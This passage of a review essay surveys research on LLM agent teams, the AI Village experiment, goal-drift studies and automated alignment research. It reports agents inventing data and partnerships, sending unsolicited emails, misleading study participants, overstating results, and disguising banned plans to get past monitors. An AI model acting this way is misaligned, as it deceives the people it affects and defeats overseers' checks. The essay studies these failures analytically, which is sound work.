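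Another of her results makes the scores harder to trust. With fixed structures and 32 agents, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.689. She suggests that strong models perform worse under an imposed structure, but DeepSeek, which she also treats as strong, scored 0.978 in the same set-up. The harness or the judge may have lowered Claude's score, and could have affected the comparison of protocols too.

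The size of the experiment is also unclear. The abstract gives 25,000 tasks, the text gives more than 25,000 runs across 20,810 configurations, and the table of experiments adds up to 20,810 tasks. This doesn't change the scores, but a reader can't tell how many separate tasks some of them are based on. The paper's single author designed the experiment, generated the tasks artificially and analysed the results. She promises to release the data and prompts, but only once a journal or conference accepts the paper. It is reasonable to treat the ranking of protocols as a promising finding and the exact percentages as provisional.

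The experiment didn't test whether agents choose good work, because the experimenter supplied every task and the agents decided only which part of it to take. An agent that declined to take part could say that it had nothing to add, but not that the recall was a bad idea or that the company should fix its delivery page first. Dochkina doesn't propose letting agents decide which tasks are worth doing either. In a framework she has not yet tested, only people control the mission and values. Agents may propose changes to standards for people to approve, and they adjust details such as batch sizes by themselves.

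### Agents that add tasks to a shared plan

Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, gave agents a little more say over the work itself. In their system, called LATTE, a lead agent and four workers maintain a shared graph of subtasks. An arrow from one subtask to another means that the first must finish before the second can start, and each subtask has a status and, once somebody takes it, an owner. The subtasks that are ready to start make up the frontier:

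*frontier = {subtasks that are pending and whose prerequisites are all done}*

A run works like this:

1. The lead reads the assignment and draws up a first graph, with about four subtasks on average.
2. In each round, the software finds the frontier and gives each idle worker at most one subtask from it. The lead can also assign subtasks, and idle workers can claim them.
3. The workers work in parallel. Each sees only its own subtask and the ones directly before it, while the lead sees the whole graph. A worker that discovers missing work adds a new subtask.
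4. If a worker has done nothing for four rounds, the software alerts the lead, which can free the subtask for another worker. The lead can also ask a second agent to check a finished subtask.
5. The run ends when every subtask is done, or after 40 rounds.

For example, a worker cleaning a dataset may learn what the data contain and add three analyses, which other workers then run in parallel. Because the workers are proposing tasks, it matters who approves them. Mieczkowski and colleagues write that the lead accepts or rejects changes to the graph, but their published algorithm applies the changes without this step. Anyone who wants LATTE to include an approval step would need to check that the code has one.

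The experiment compared LATTE with four other teams: a lead that directs workers by message, five equal agents that message each other, a lead that fixes the whole graph at the start, and MetaGPT, a 2023 system that passes work through fixed roles such as product manager, architect and engineer. Each team did three assignments ten times with each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, for a total of 300 runs. The agents had to find three patterns planted in 400 invented employee records, fix eight bugs in a signal-processing library, and extend a text-processing library. Software tests scored the results, which is more reliable than asking a language model to judge them.

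| Team | Accuracy | Tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 80% | 148,000 | 3.5 |
| Equal agents | 74% | 419,000 | 3.7 |
| Lead and workers | 70% | 379,000 | 5.9 |
| Graph fixed at the start | 58% | 297,000 | 6.0 |
| MetaGPT | 34% | 397,000 | 11.5 |

These averages leave out unsuccessful trials, apparently those in which a team never finished. LATTE's lead over the equal agents isn't statistically significant for either accuracy (p = 0.16) or speed (p = 0.34), but LATTE was clearly less wasteful. The equal agents overwrote each other's earlier work 35.4 times per run, compared with 4.3 times for LATTE, and used almost three times as many tokens. Both teams fixed all the bugs in the debugging assignment, but the equal agents were much less efficient.

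The comparison with the fixed graph is more relevant to proposing tasks. When the agents extended the library, they knew every required function in advance, and LATTE and the fixed-graph team both scored 40%. When they had to debug, nobody could list the work in advance, and LATTE scored 100% while the fixed-graph team scored 44%. These results fit the idea that being able to add subtasks matters mainly when the work is uncertain. But the fixed-graph team also couldn't claim subtasks, reassign stuck ones or add checks, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from adding subtasks.

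MetaGPT's low score is weak evidence, because its code is three years old and it sometimes put files where its own design specified instead of where the assignment required. Mieczkowski and colleagues also designed both LATTE and the three assignments, all of which they note divide naturally into parts.

Equal agents scored slightly higher than a led team in this experiment, the reverse of the result in Dochkina's pilot. This is probably because the equal agents here could message each other and got the latest test results every round, whereas Dochkina's Shared agents had only a record of past roles. Together, the experiments suggest that an up-to-date view of the work matters more than who assigns the roles. LATTE provides that view in a shared graph that records finished and ongoing work, so agents don't have to wait their turn.

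### What carries over from human teams

Research on human teams is much older and larger. Tubre and Collins (2000), in *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited*, pooled earlier studies of role ambiguity, or uncertainty about what one's job requires. They found a correlation of −0.21 with job performance, so role ambiguity accounts for roughly 4% (0.21 squared) of the variation in performance. Role conflict, or facing incompatible demands, had a negligible correlation of −0.07. *A meta-analysis of work demand stressors and job performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) pooled 169 samples with 35,265 employees and also found a negative correlation for role ambiguity. These correlations don't show that clearer roles would raise performance, since managers may give their best people the clearest jobs.

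Part of this probably applies to agents too. A person with an unclear role lacks information, and an agent that lacks the same information will also duplicate work or leave gaps. But unclear roles also worry and frustrate people, which has no obvious counterpart in an agent. We therefore can't use the human figures to estimate how large the effect would be for agents.

Teams also depend on shared mental models, which are similar understandings of the task and of one another that let members anticipate what a colleague will do. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, combined 65 studies of 3,738 groups, covering both shared mental models and transactive memory, in which members know different things and know who knows what. Groups with more of either tended to perform better, even after allowing for how well they worked together and how motivated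 they were. The original data favoured distributed knowledge. An update by Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, found that shared knowledge was more strongly related to performance, and distributed knowledge to how teams work together. This research therefore doesn't settle whether every agent should read everything or just know which colleague to ask.

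Sharing documents may not be enough to give agents a shared understanding of their work. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) analysed 23 studies of teams according to how researchers had measured shared understanding. When researchers used a network method to map how members connected ideas about the task, the similarity between members' maps had a correlation of 0.31 with good teamwork. When they ignored those connections, the correlation was 0.05. People can agree on each item in a questionnaire and still have different ideas of how the items fit together. Two agents that read the same meeting notes could likewise draw different conclusions about what to do next, although agents running the same model may differ less than people do.

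Better software may remove some of the need for a shared understanding. LATTE's workers did well while seeing only a small part of the project, probably because the graph kept them from starting the same subtask or starting one too early.

The argument for fixed roles depends more on human limits. People need training and time to change jobs, and Dochkina argues that fixed roles impose this limit on agents that can switch from architect to analyst without retraining. That is roughly true of skills, since the same model can do both jobs, but roles also serve other purposes in a company. On Anthropic's rosters, an agent's role determines which tools it gets, and people use the role to decide where to send a question. Dochkina's teams contained no people, so nobody needed to find the agent responsible for last week's figures. If the complaints agent were an analyst on Monday and a refunds manager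 on Tuesday, it might do both jobs well, but the support manager would have no record of its work on refunds to help her decide how closely to check it.

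## The AI Village: open-ended goals and goals the agents chose

The agents in Dochkina's experiment could choose their role in a task but not the task itself. In the AI Village, agents from competing companies get a broad goal, such as raising money for charity, and decide for themselves how to pursue it. In some weeks they also choose the goal.

AI Digest, a project of the American non-profit Sage, has run the Village in public since April 2025. Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in a shared group chat. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews the first nine months from the organisers' side. In that time, 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek worked on 16 goals, each for 20 to 80 hours of running time. The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. About a year later, it had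 27 agents running for eight hours a day, according to *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* by Kozobarich, an outside observer.

On each turn, the harness gives an agent its goal, the recent chat and its memory file, and the agent takes one action, such as a click or a message. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to the memory file, which it condenses when the file gets too long. Kozobarich points out that this process tends to preserve conclusions without the doubts attached to them. An agent can read "I checked the document" in its notes and find no record of how well it checked.

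Tekofsky calls the results existence proofs, because they show that a behaviour can happen but not how often it would happen elsewhere. The Village runs one copy of each model, and each copy has its own accumulated memory, so a bad habit may come from the model or from something that copy wrote down months ago.

### What the broad goals produced

| Goal in 2025 | Result | Help from people |
|---|---|---|
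| Raise money for charity | About $2,000 | Viewers took an active part in the chat |
| Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people | 23 people at an event in a San Francisco park | Viewers took an active part in the chat |
| Run competing merchandise stores | About $200 in sales | Chat open to viewers for part of the goal |
| Run an experiment on human subjects | 39 participants | Chat closed to viewers |
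| Build a following on Substack | 98 subscribers for the most popular blog | Chat closed, but viewers were often the audience |

Tekofsky describes the agents' achievements after the chat closed as almost fully autonomous. The merchandise sales fit that description least well because, by her chronology, the organisers closed the chat midway through the competition. Some customers were Village viewers, so some sales probably reflect curiosity about the experiment more than the agents' skill at selling.

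The human-subjects experiment recruited real participants but produced almost no science. The agents wanted to study how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it, but Tekofsky notes that their design had no control condition. According to the Village's online timeline, they needed 126 responses and never implemented the conditions they meant to compare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes these timeline summaries for AI Digest, which warns that they may contain errors, but this one matches Tekofsky's account on the main points. The organisers had to stop the agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval.

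In a few side experiments, the organisers gave a Village goal to a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole group. This informal evidence suggests that adding agents isn't enough to divide a broad goal into separate jobs.

The results from 2026 are similarly modest. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reports that in February five people filled six 30-gallon bags with litter at a park clean-up organised by the agents. The organisers' message that week confirms that clean-up events took place, but the number of bags comes from the model-written summary. In April, the agents marked the Village's first anniversary with a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, which one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, announced on a forum as "an interesting experiment in AI coordination". Kozobarich reports that the agents worried that donors wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI, and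 put more effort into proving that the donation links were genuine than into reaching donors. Outreach had become harder because by then the agents had rules against contacting strangers.

### How agents lost sight of a goal

OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets. It also made up placeholder data when it couldn't find the real thing, and later forgot that the data was fake. While the agents were planning the park event, o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts. The list didn't exist, but the other agents believed the claim and the group lost more than eight hours. After months of this, the organisers removed o3.

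Later models did better. Tekofsky writes that GPT-5.2 hasn't shown o3's failures, and that Gemini 3 Pro persists through setbacks where Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 games in a chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed 8 of each. Opus worked faster, but these counts don't measure whether it chose its work better. Even the agents of late 2025 often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. Carlini's compiler agents and Cursor's equal agents had trouble at roughly the same point.

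Agents also let a proposal grow until nobody could carry it out. In August 2025, the organisers encouraged them to brainstorm uses for a tool that could ask people to do physical tasks. Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scaled this down to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the agents had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of civic infrastructure and a schedule across 24 time zones, praising each other's ideas throughout. Kozobarich observes that each step made sense given the one before. According to the timeline, the agents then spent two full days unable to share a working form link.

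The agents had only one proposal, so a cap on the number of open proposals would not help here, though it would help with a flood of small ideas. A person would have to limit the proposal's size, for example by asking for the smallest version that ten people could try this week.

### Emails to strangers

Several of the broad goals required other people's attention, which the agents often sought by email. While working on reducing poverty and promoting a puzzle game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails. Only dozens arrived, because the rest went to addresses that didn't exist. Most of the 300 contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities.

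Kozobarich traces how one of these claims developed. The agents had built a web page that checks whether someone qualifies for benefits, and the charity Heifer International sent back a polite rejection, probably an automatic one. They recorded this in memory as "social proof" that the page was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer was using it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. (The timeline says that the charities sent no responses at all, so its summary either missed the rejection or didn't count it.)

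The organisers reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did. That rate, less than one in 1,700, is a poor estimate of how often the agents made false claims, because many of the falsehoods came with no sign of intent.

On December 22, 2025, the organisers set a goal for the holiday week: "Do random acts of kindness!" They didn't tell the agents to email anyone. According to Tekofsky, the agents decided to send thank-you emails, answer requests from viewers and offer technical support.

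On Christmas Day, one of the emails reached Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, who objected angrily in public. Willison traced the email to the Village and argued that a thank-you note from an AI system can't feel meaningful. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) also records complaints from Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, and Dan Abramov, a well-known web developer.

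Adam Binksmith, the director of Sage, replied to Willison's post and, as Gizmodo reported, acknowledged that Pike had had "a strong negative experience". In a later review, Tekofsky conceded that some recipients experienced the emails as spam, and listed the episode among those that led the organisers to change the agents' guidance. The organisers now ask the agents not to send unsolicited messages to people.

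The number of emails is uncertain. According to the model-written summary, the agents sent hundreds, but Tekofsky's review doesn't confirm this. She gives no figure for that week, and her figure of 300 refers to the earlier outreach.

Sending the emails was a plausible way to pursue the goal, and the agents didn't have to break into anything to do it. The goal named a result but didn't specify how anyone would recognise it. An agent can count the emails it has sent, but it can't see a recipient's irritation unless the recipient complains. Sending another email also took the agents almost no effort. The support manager in the complaints example chose to spend four minutes reading each proposal, but Pike hadn't agreed to read the agents' emails.

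After the complaints, the agents wrote internal documents about kindness with consent and built a prototype of an opt-in platform, neither of which disturbed strangers. But the organisers could have asked for consent at the start, and the earlier campaigns had given them a reason to.

### Weeks in which the agents chose the goal

The organisers had given the agents short holidays without an assigned goal since May 2025. Three later weeks have fuller records: AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) and the February 2026 page that reports the park clean-up. Each record combines the organisers' opening message with a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

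| Week | Organisers' conditions | Finished | Went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 6–10, 2025 | No documents or spreadsheets, and no reports of supposed bugs | Six pieces of computer-generated art, interactive timelines, a news digest | o3's bot for posting NASA's daily astronomy picture still didn't run |
| December 8–12, 2025 | Something entirely new, with clearing the inbox as a side task | An activity dashboard, an 11,000-word guide to managing memory, essays | Gemini 2.5 Pro needed two and a half days to receive one file |
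| February 16–20, 2026 | Something new, without sleeping, waiting or monitoring | A timeline of 487 events in Village history, a handbook of more than 45 sections, 52 essays | Several code uploads failed without the agents noticing |

The organisers' conditions show what they expected the agents to do without them. In October they asked for a week without documents, and by the third day Claude Opus 4.1 was writing an "AI Ethics and Governance Framework". In December, two Gemini agents began by cataloguing imaginary computer faults in an "Atlas of Friction", but dropped the project when an organiser told them that nearly all of the faults were their own misclicks. Kozobarich describes an earlier incident in which correction failed. Agents searched all day for a document they had hallucinated, then treated the organisers' denial that it existed as gaslighting.

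There is little evidence that anyone outside the Village used the results. The summaries describe several projects as useful but don't give the number of users. Much of the February work was about the Village itself, including its history, its handbook, a directory of its websites and a map of which agents had worked together. Kozobarich found that the agents write guides without pointing newcomers to them and build histories that nobody reads. The more likely cases of outside use involved a person who wanted to take part. In December, Claude Opus 4.5 exchanged letters about AI consciousness with several people, and in February it published an article with Mark Carrigan, a researcher at the University of Manchester, inviting others to design their own villages.

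The summaries are reliable enough to show what the agents attempted, but less reliable about what they achieved. The December summary credits them with "successful inbox zero campaigns", but Tekofsky reports that Gemini 3 Pro cleared its inbox by archiving every email at once. According to the February summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 52 essays in a single day, but it had written 24 of them before that day. The same summary includes the claim that the agents' historical timeline had reached "100% date accuracy", then describes how GPT-5.2 found 34 events with the wrong dates.

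In these weeks the agents came closer to what Castelfranchi calls goal autonomy than they did with assigned goals, but the organisers still required them to choose something. An agent that saw nothing worth doing could not act on that judgement, especially in February, when the message included an instruction to keep performing actions. The agents may have written some of the handbooks and essays because of that instruction.

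### Agents without a task in the laboratory

Laboratory studies remove some of these complications. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, tools for listing, reading and writing files. In each run, the agent proposed a task, solved it, and could save notes to a long-term memory file. These notes and any other files it created carried over to later runs, but the messages from the previous run did not.

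The agent solved its own tasks very well but chose them poorly. It built a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a prime number checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising perfect and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that such exercises are common in language models' training data. The agent also repeated itself, because it sometimes failed to record a completed task, or recorded the result without the task. Its choices were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to save the task, the action and the outcome together.

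When a person asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its next choice but didn't save the request, so the request soon stopped affecting what it chose. An agent could likewise lose a manager's reason for rejecting a proposal unless the harness stores that reason automatically. Anthropic preserves feedback by turning it into shared checklists.

Nachkov and colleagues report observations without counts, and results from a model this small are weak evidence of what larger ones would propose. The Village's much larger models chose more ambitious projects, but they also returned often to familiar forms such as dashboards and handbooks. Larger models may therefore still favor well-known exercises, though more sophisticated ones.

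Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six larger models, with three runs of ten cycles for each. The prompt told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. It had a memory and could message a human operator, but it couldn't browse the web or run code. The runs fell into three groups:

- In seven runs, including all six by GPT-5 and o3, the agent set itself a project. One o3 agent designed a routing algorithm based on ant colonies, wrote a program to test it, and looked for bugs by reasoning through code it couldn't run.
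- In four runs, the agent experimented on itself, for example by predicting its own next action.
- In seven runs, including all three by Claude Opus 4.1, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

Szeider describes some of the models as deterministic, but three runs are weak evidence for that. An agent that started projects only half the time would still have a one in eight chance of doing so in all three runs. Szeider also ran the models at low temperature settings, which make output less random. The prompt may also have encouraged introspection, because it told each agent "You exist in cycles" and gave it little to work with except its own notes. When Opus 4.1, one of the models Szeider tested, had a computer and internet access in the Village's October week, it began by researching online courses.

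No agent in the 18 runs asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running beyond its session. This is mildly reassuring for those who worry that agents will gather resources and resist shutdown. But it is a weak test, because that worry is about agents with an objective that more time and access would advance, and these agents were given no objective.

### How models and people choose goals

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions to attempt, then guessed its recipe, an ordered list of two or four ingredients. The player learned only whether the guess was right. Some recipes contained clues to others. The game ended with a surprise test on every potion, so a player who had kept brewing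 the same one would do badly.

People usually explored, learned several recipes and then rehearsed them. Molinaro and colleagues measured how evenly players spread their choices by entropy:

*H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of turns spent on potion *i*. A player who divides the turns evenly among all six scores ln 6, or about 1.79, and one who always picks the same potion scores 0. People averaged 1.67, which is equivalent to dividing the turns evenly among about 5.3 potions. Most of the models scored lower.

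GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did much worse on the test, because they tended to find one recipe and repeat it. An agent that behaved this way with a standing objective might keep rewriting error messages long after the first rewrite solved the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly every recipe and resembled people on several measures of choice, though its runs varied less than people did.

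GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. When the researchers prompted it to think step by step, its test results improved, but its choice of goals stayed much the same. They reached the same conclusions when the newer GPT-5.4 played the on-screen version that people had used. Still, a potion game is very different from a company, and no one had told the players to learn all the recipes, so repeating a success wasn't exactly a mistake. Molinaro and colleagues also say that matching human choices isn't always desirable. The more useful finding for a team that wants varied proposals is that copies of the same model made similar choices, so asking five of them would probably add less variety than asking five people.

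### Measuring drift from a goal

The Village agents drifted from their goals without anyone pressuring them to. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, a 2025 conference paper, Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured how agents behave under such pressure. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned. Every stock served one of these goals at the expense of the other, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following.

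The pressure came from news about successful competitors, emails from unhappy stakeholders and distracting technical questions, along with favourable news once the agent had begun to drift. None of the messages directly told the agent to change its goal. The drift score compares the share of available money that the agent puts into the right stocks with and without pressure:

*drift = share without pressure − share under pressure*

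An agent that invests 90% of its money correctly without pressure but only 40% under pressure scores 0.5. Arike and colleagues ran 20 versions of each test, with 30 trading quarters under pressure.

The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two more capable models, drifted most. When the goal was emissions, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the prompt said that this was the agent's only goal and told it to ignore the other.

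Not all of this drift is clearly a fault. A human manager might reasonably reconsider if a fund's stakeholders complained about its emissions. The messages worked best when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example by suggesting that a change would benefit pension funds. If an organisation wants its agent to keep to a goal despite objections from the organisation's own stakeholders, it has to tell the agent so.

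In a second version of the test, the agent was told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 simulations. But after the longest profit phase, 64 quarters, and with pressure added, it failed to sell many of the wrong stocks it already held, scoring 0.72 on a separate measure of inaction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The agents were generally worse at ending old commitments than at avoiding new ones.

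To find the cause, Arike and colleagues filled the profit phase with one repeated token. The agents drifted much less, so the length of the text wasn't the main problem. Filling the phase with examples of the agent replying nonsensically made the agents more likely to fail, which suggests that they were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of these correlations weren't statistically significant. But when the researchers erased the history and kept the portfolio, a longer profit phase no longer increased the drift.

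Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a more explicit prompt. Under the original pressure, goal drift stayed at or very near zero for 30 quarters in all the newer models.

The newer models did much worse when they took over from a weaker agent. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters, then gave its full history to each newer model. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. After a longer test that included a change of goal, most models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, and only GPT-5.1 fully recovered every time. Early results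 from a simulated emergency room suggest that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

In another test, the agents pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of each agent's input, to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. A team that changes an agent's objective would therefore be safer starting a new session with the new objective and a short account of the current work than editing the instructions above a long history. The same precaution makes sense when a team replaces an agent's model, since a better model may otherwise pick up the old model's mistakes along with its notes.

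## Research agents that propose and run their own studies

A research agent has to keep proposing work even if its objective never changes, because nobody can list in advance all the steps of a study whose answer is unknown. Each study involves choosing a question, proposing a method, running it and judging the result. For example, a researcher might ask why chatbots flatter their users, propose retraining one on blunter answers, do the training, and check whether the flattery declined. An agent may be good at one of these steps and poor at another, and people can choose to do any of them themselves.

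### Ten failures to fix

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose the questions themselves and left the methods to agents. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train a language model out of an alignment failure, meaning a behaviour that its developers don't want. Kirchner works at Anthropic and Chen was in its fellows programme, so this is partly a company's test of its own model. The study covers ten failures:

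| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request wrapped in a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
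| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Each agent's briefing defined one failure, named three to five public benchmarks for it, gave the target model's current score on each, and stated the rules. It didn't suggest a method. The targets were small open models, and a run went like this:

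1. Four agents survey the published research and write a shared summary.
2. Five researcher agents start work on the same failure. Each reads the summary and a leaderboard of earlier results, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and picks one.
3. The agent describes its method in a short paper before it sees any result. Monitoring agents compare the paper with the code, and reject any method that trains on benchmark data or copies a stronger model's answers.
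4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU (the type of chip used for training), and a separate evaluator scores it.
5. The agent posts the result and the code to a forum that all five can read. It then begins a fresh session with a memory file and proposes something else, for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop improving.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

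*closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)*

The agents were scored on how much of the gap to the maximum score their methods closed on each benchmark. Raising a model from 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1, for example, closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks would therefore score 0, even though the ordinary average is 33%, so an agent couldn't score well by improving only the easy benchmarks. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

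Scores rose for all ten failures. For each one, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These checks make it unlikely that the agents merely found ways to raise scores on particular tests.

Most of the proposals were conventional. For sycophancy, 98% used the same basic method, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used another standard technique. Agents that explored a wider range of ideas did no better. Chen and colleagues also ran two agents that were required to propose methods that a language model rated as novel. Their winning methods did at least as well as the usual method on the scored benchmarks, but in open-ended conversations one did much better and the other did worse.

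Sharing results on the forum seemed to help. The agents working on sycophancy closed 23.3% of the gap with the forum and 17.1% without it. In a separate comparison, they closed 29.4% with the literature survey and 20.7% without it. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition was run only once, so these figures are weak evidence at best.

### A comparison with 28 researchers

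For a human baseline, 28 people submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea, trained the target model three times with different random seeds, and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

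The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On the four failures where a human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, the average was 8.6 hours. At about $4 an hour per agent for model calls, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, excluding GPUs, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

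Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted an idea once and never saw how it did, while the agents saw a score after every attempt and could try again. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by about 2 points through luck alone, the highest score would be roughly 5 points above that method's true value.

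A second comparison tested whether agents do better when a person chooses their direction. In 30 runs, the agents had to start from one of the human ideas, and in another 30 they chose their own. The two groups did about equally well, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. This goes somewhat beyond the result, because the agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try, and both groups read the same survey of human research. People had also given both groups a great deal of guidance by choosing the failures and the benchmarks.

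Monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. Specification gaming that monitors could recognise was therefore rare, but it occurred despite several layers of checks.

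### Two questions from unpublished papers

Most research has no leaderboard. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such research with a method they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, so it couldn't look up the findings. They then asked the people who wrote the paper, who had spent months on the same problem, to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

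They ran this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One, from a team that included the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other, from a team at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving data unlike what it expects. Claude Opus 4.8 again did the work, using the open harness OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 of model calls, GPU credits and full internet access.

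The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the harness, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable draft. Both papers were still clear rejections:

| Criterion | Personas | Unexpected data |
|---|---|---|
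| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The graders objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments. The agents used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and drew conclusions that the data couldn't support. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap". Both graders also found the writing very hard to follow, and neither thought the agent had substantively answered the question.

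Both graders considered the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents' next proposals were the problem. They began with their most ambitious idea, tested it too weakly, and dropped it for something less interesting. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a direction after five. The other agent ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours and spent the rest of its time on a paper about why they didn't work. A larger model budget wouldn't obviously have helped, because each agent spent less than half of the one it had.

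A separate reviewing agent also read the agents' drafts. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it often named the same weaknesses that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, perhaps because the reviews listed fatal problems next to trivial ones. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research finding that reviews by language models focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with reviews by experts. It is also unclear whether the reviewing agent could recognise a good paper, since it never read one.

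Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw most of the same problems. That agent did find a real dataset, but it used up its budget in just over two days. Most of the money went to trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had nothing worth publishing, a constraint similar to the one in the AI Village's February week. The researchers who ran the test acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the defects the graders found, such as tiny datasets and sweeping conclusions, are hard to attribute to bias. The test is fairly good evidence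 that in mid-2026 a strong model could start an open-ended study well and then fail to change course.

### Ideas rated before and after the work

A manager who approves a proposal is predicting that it will turn out well. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how accurate such predictions are for research ideas. In their earlier study, experts who didn't know the source of each idea rated ideas from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In the new study, people carried out the ideas.

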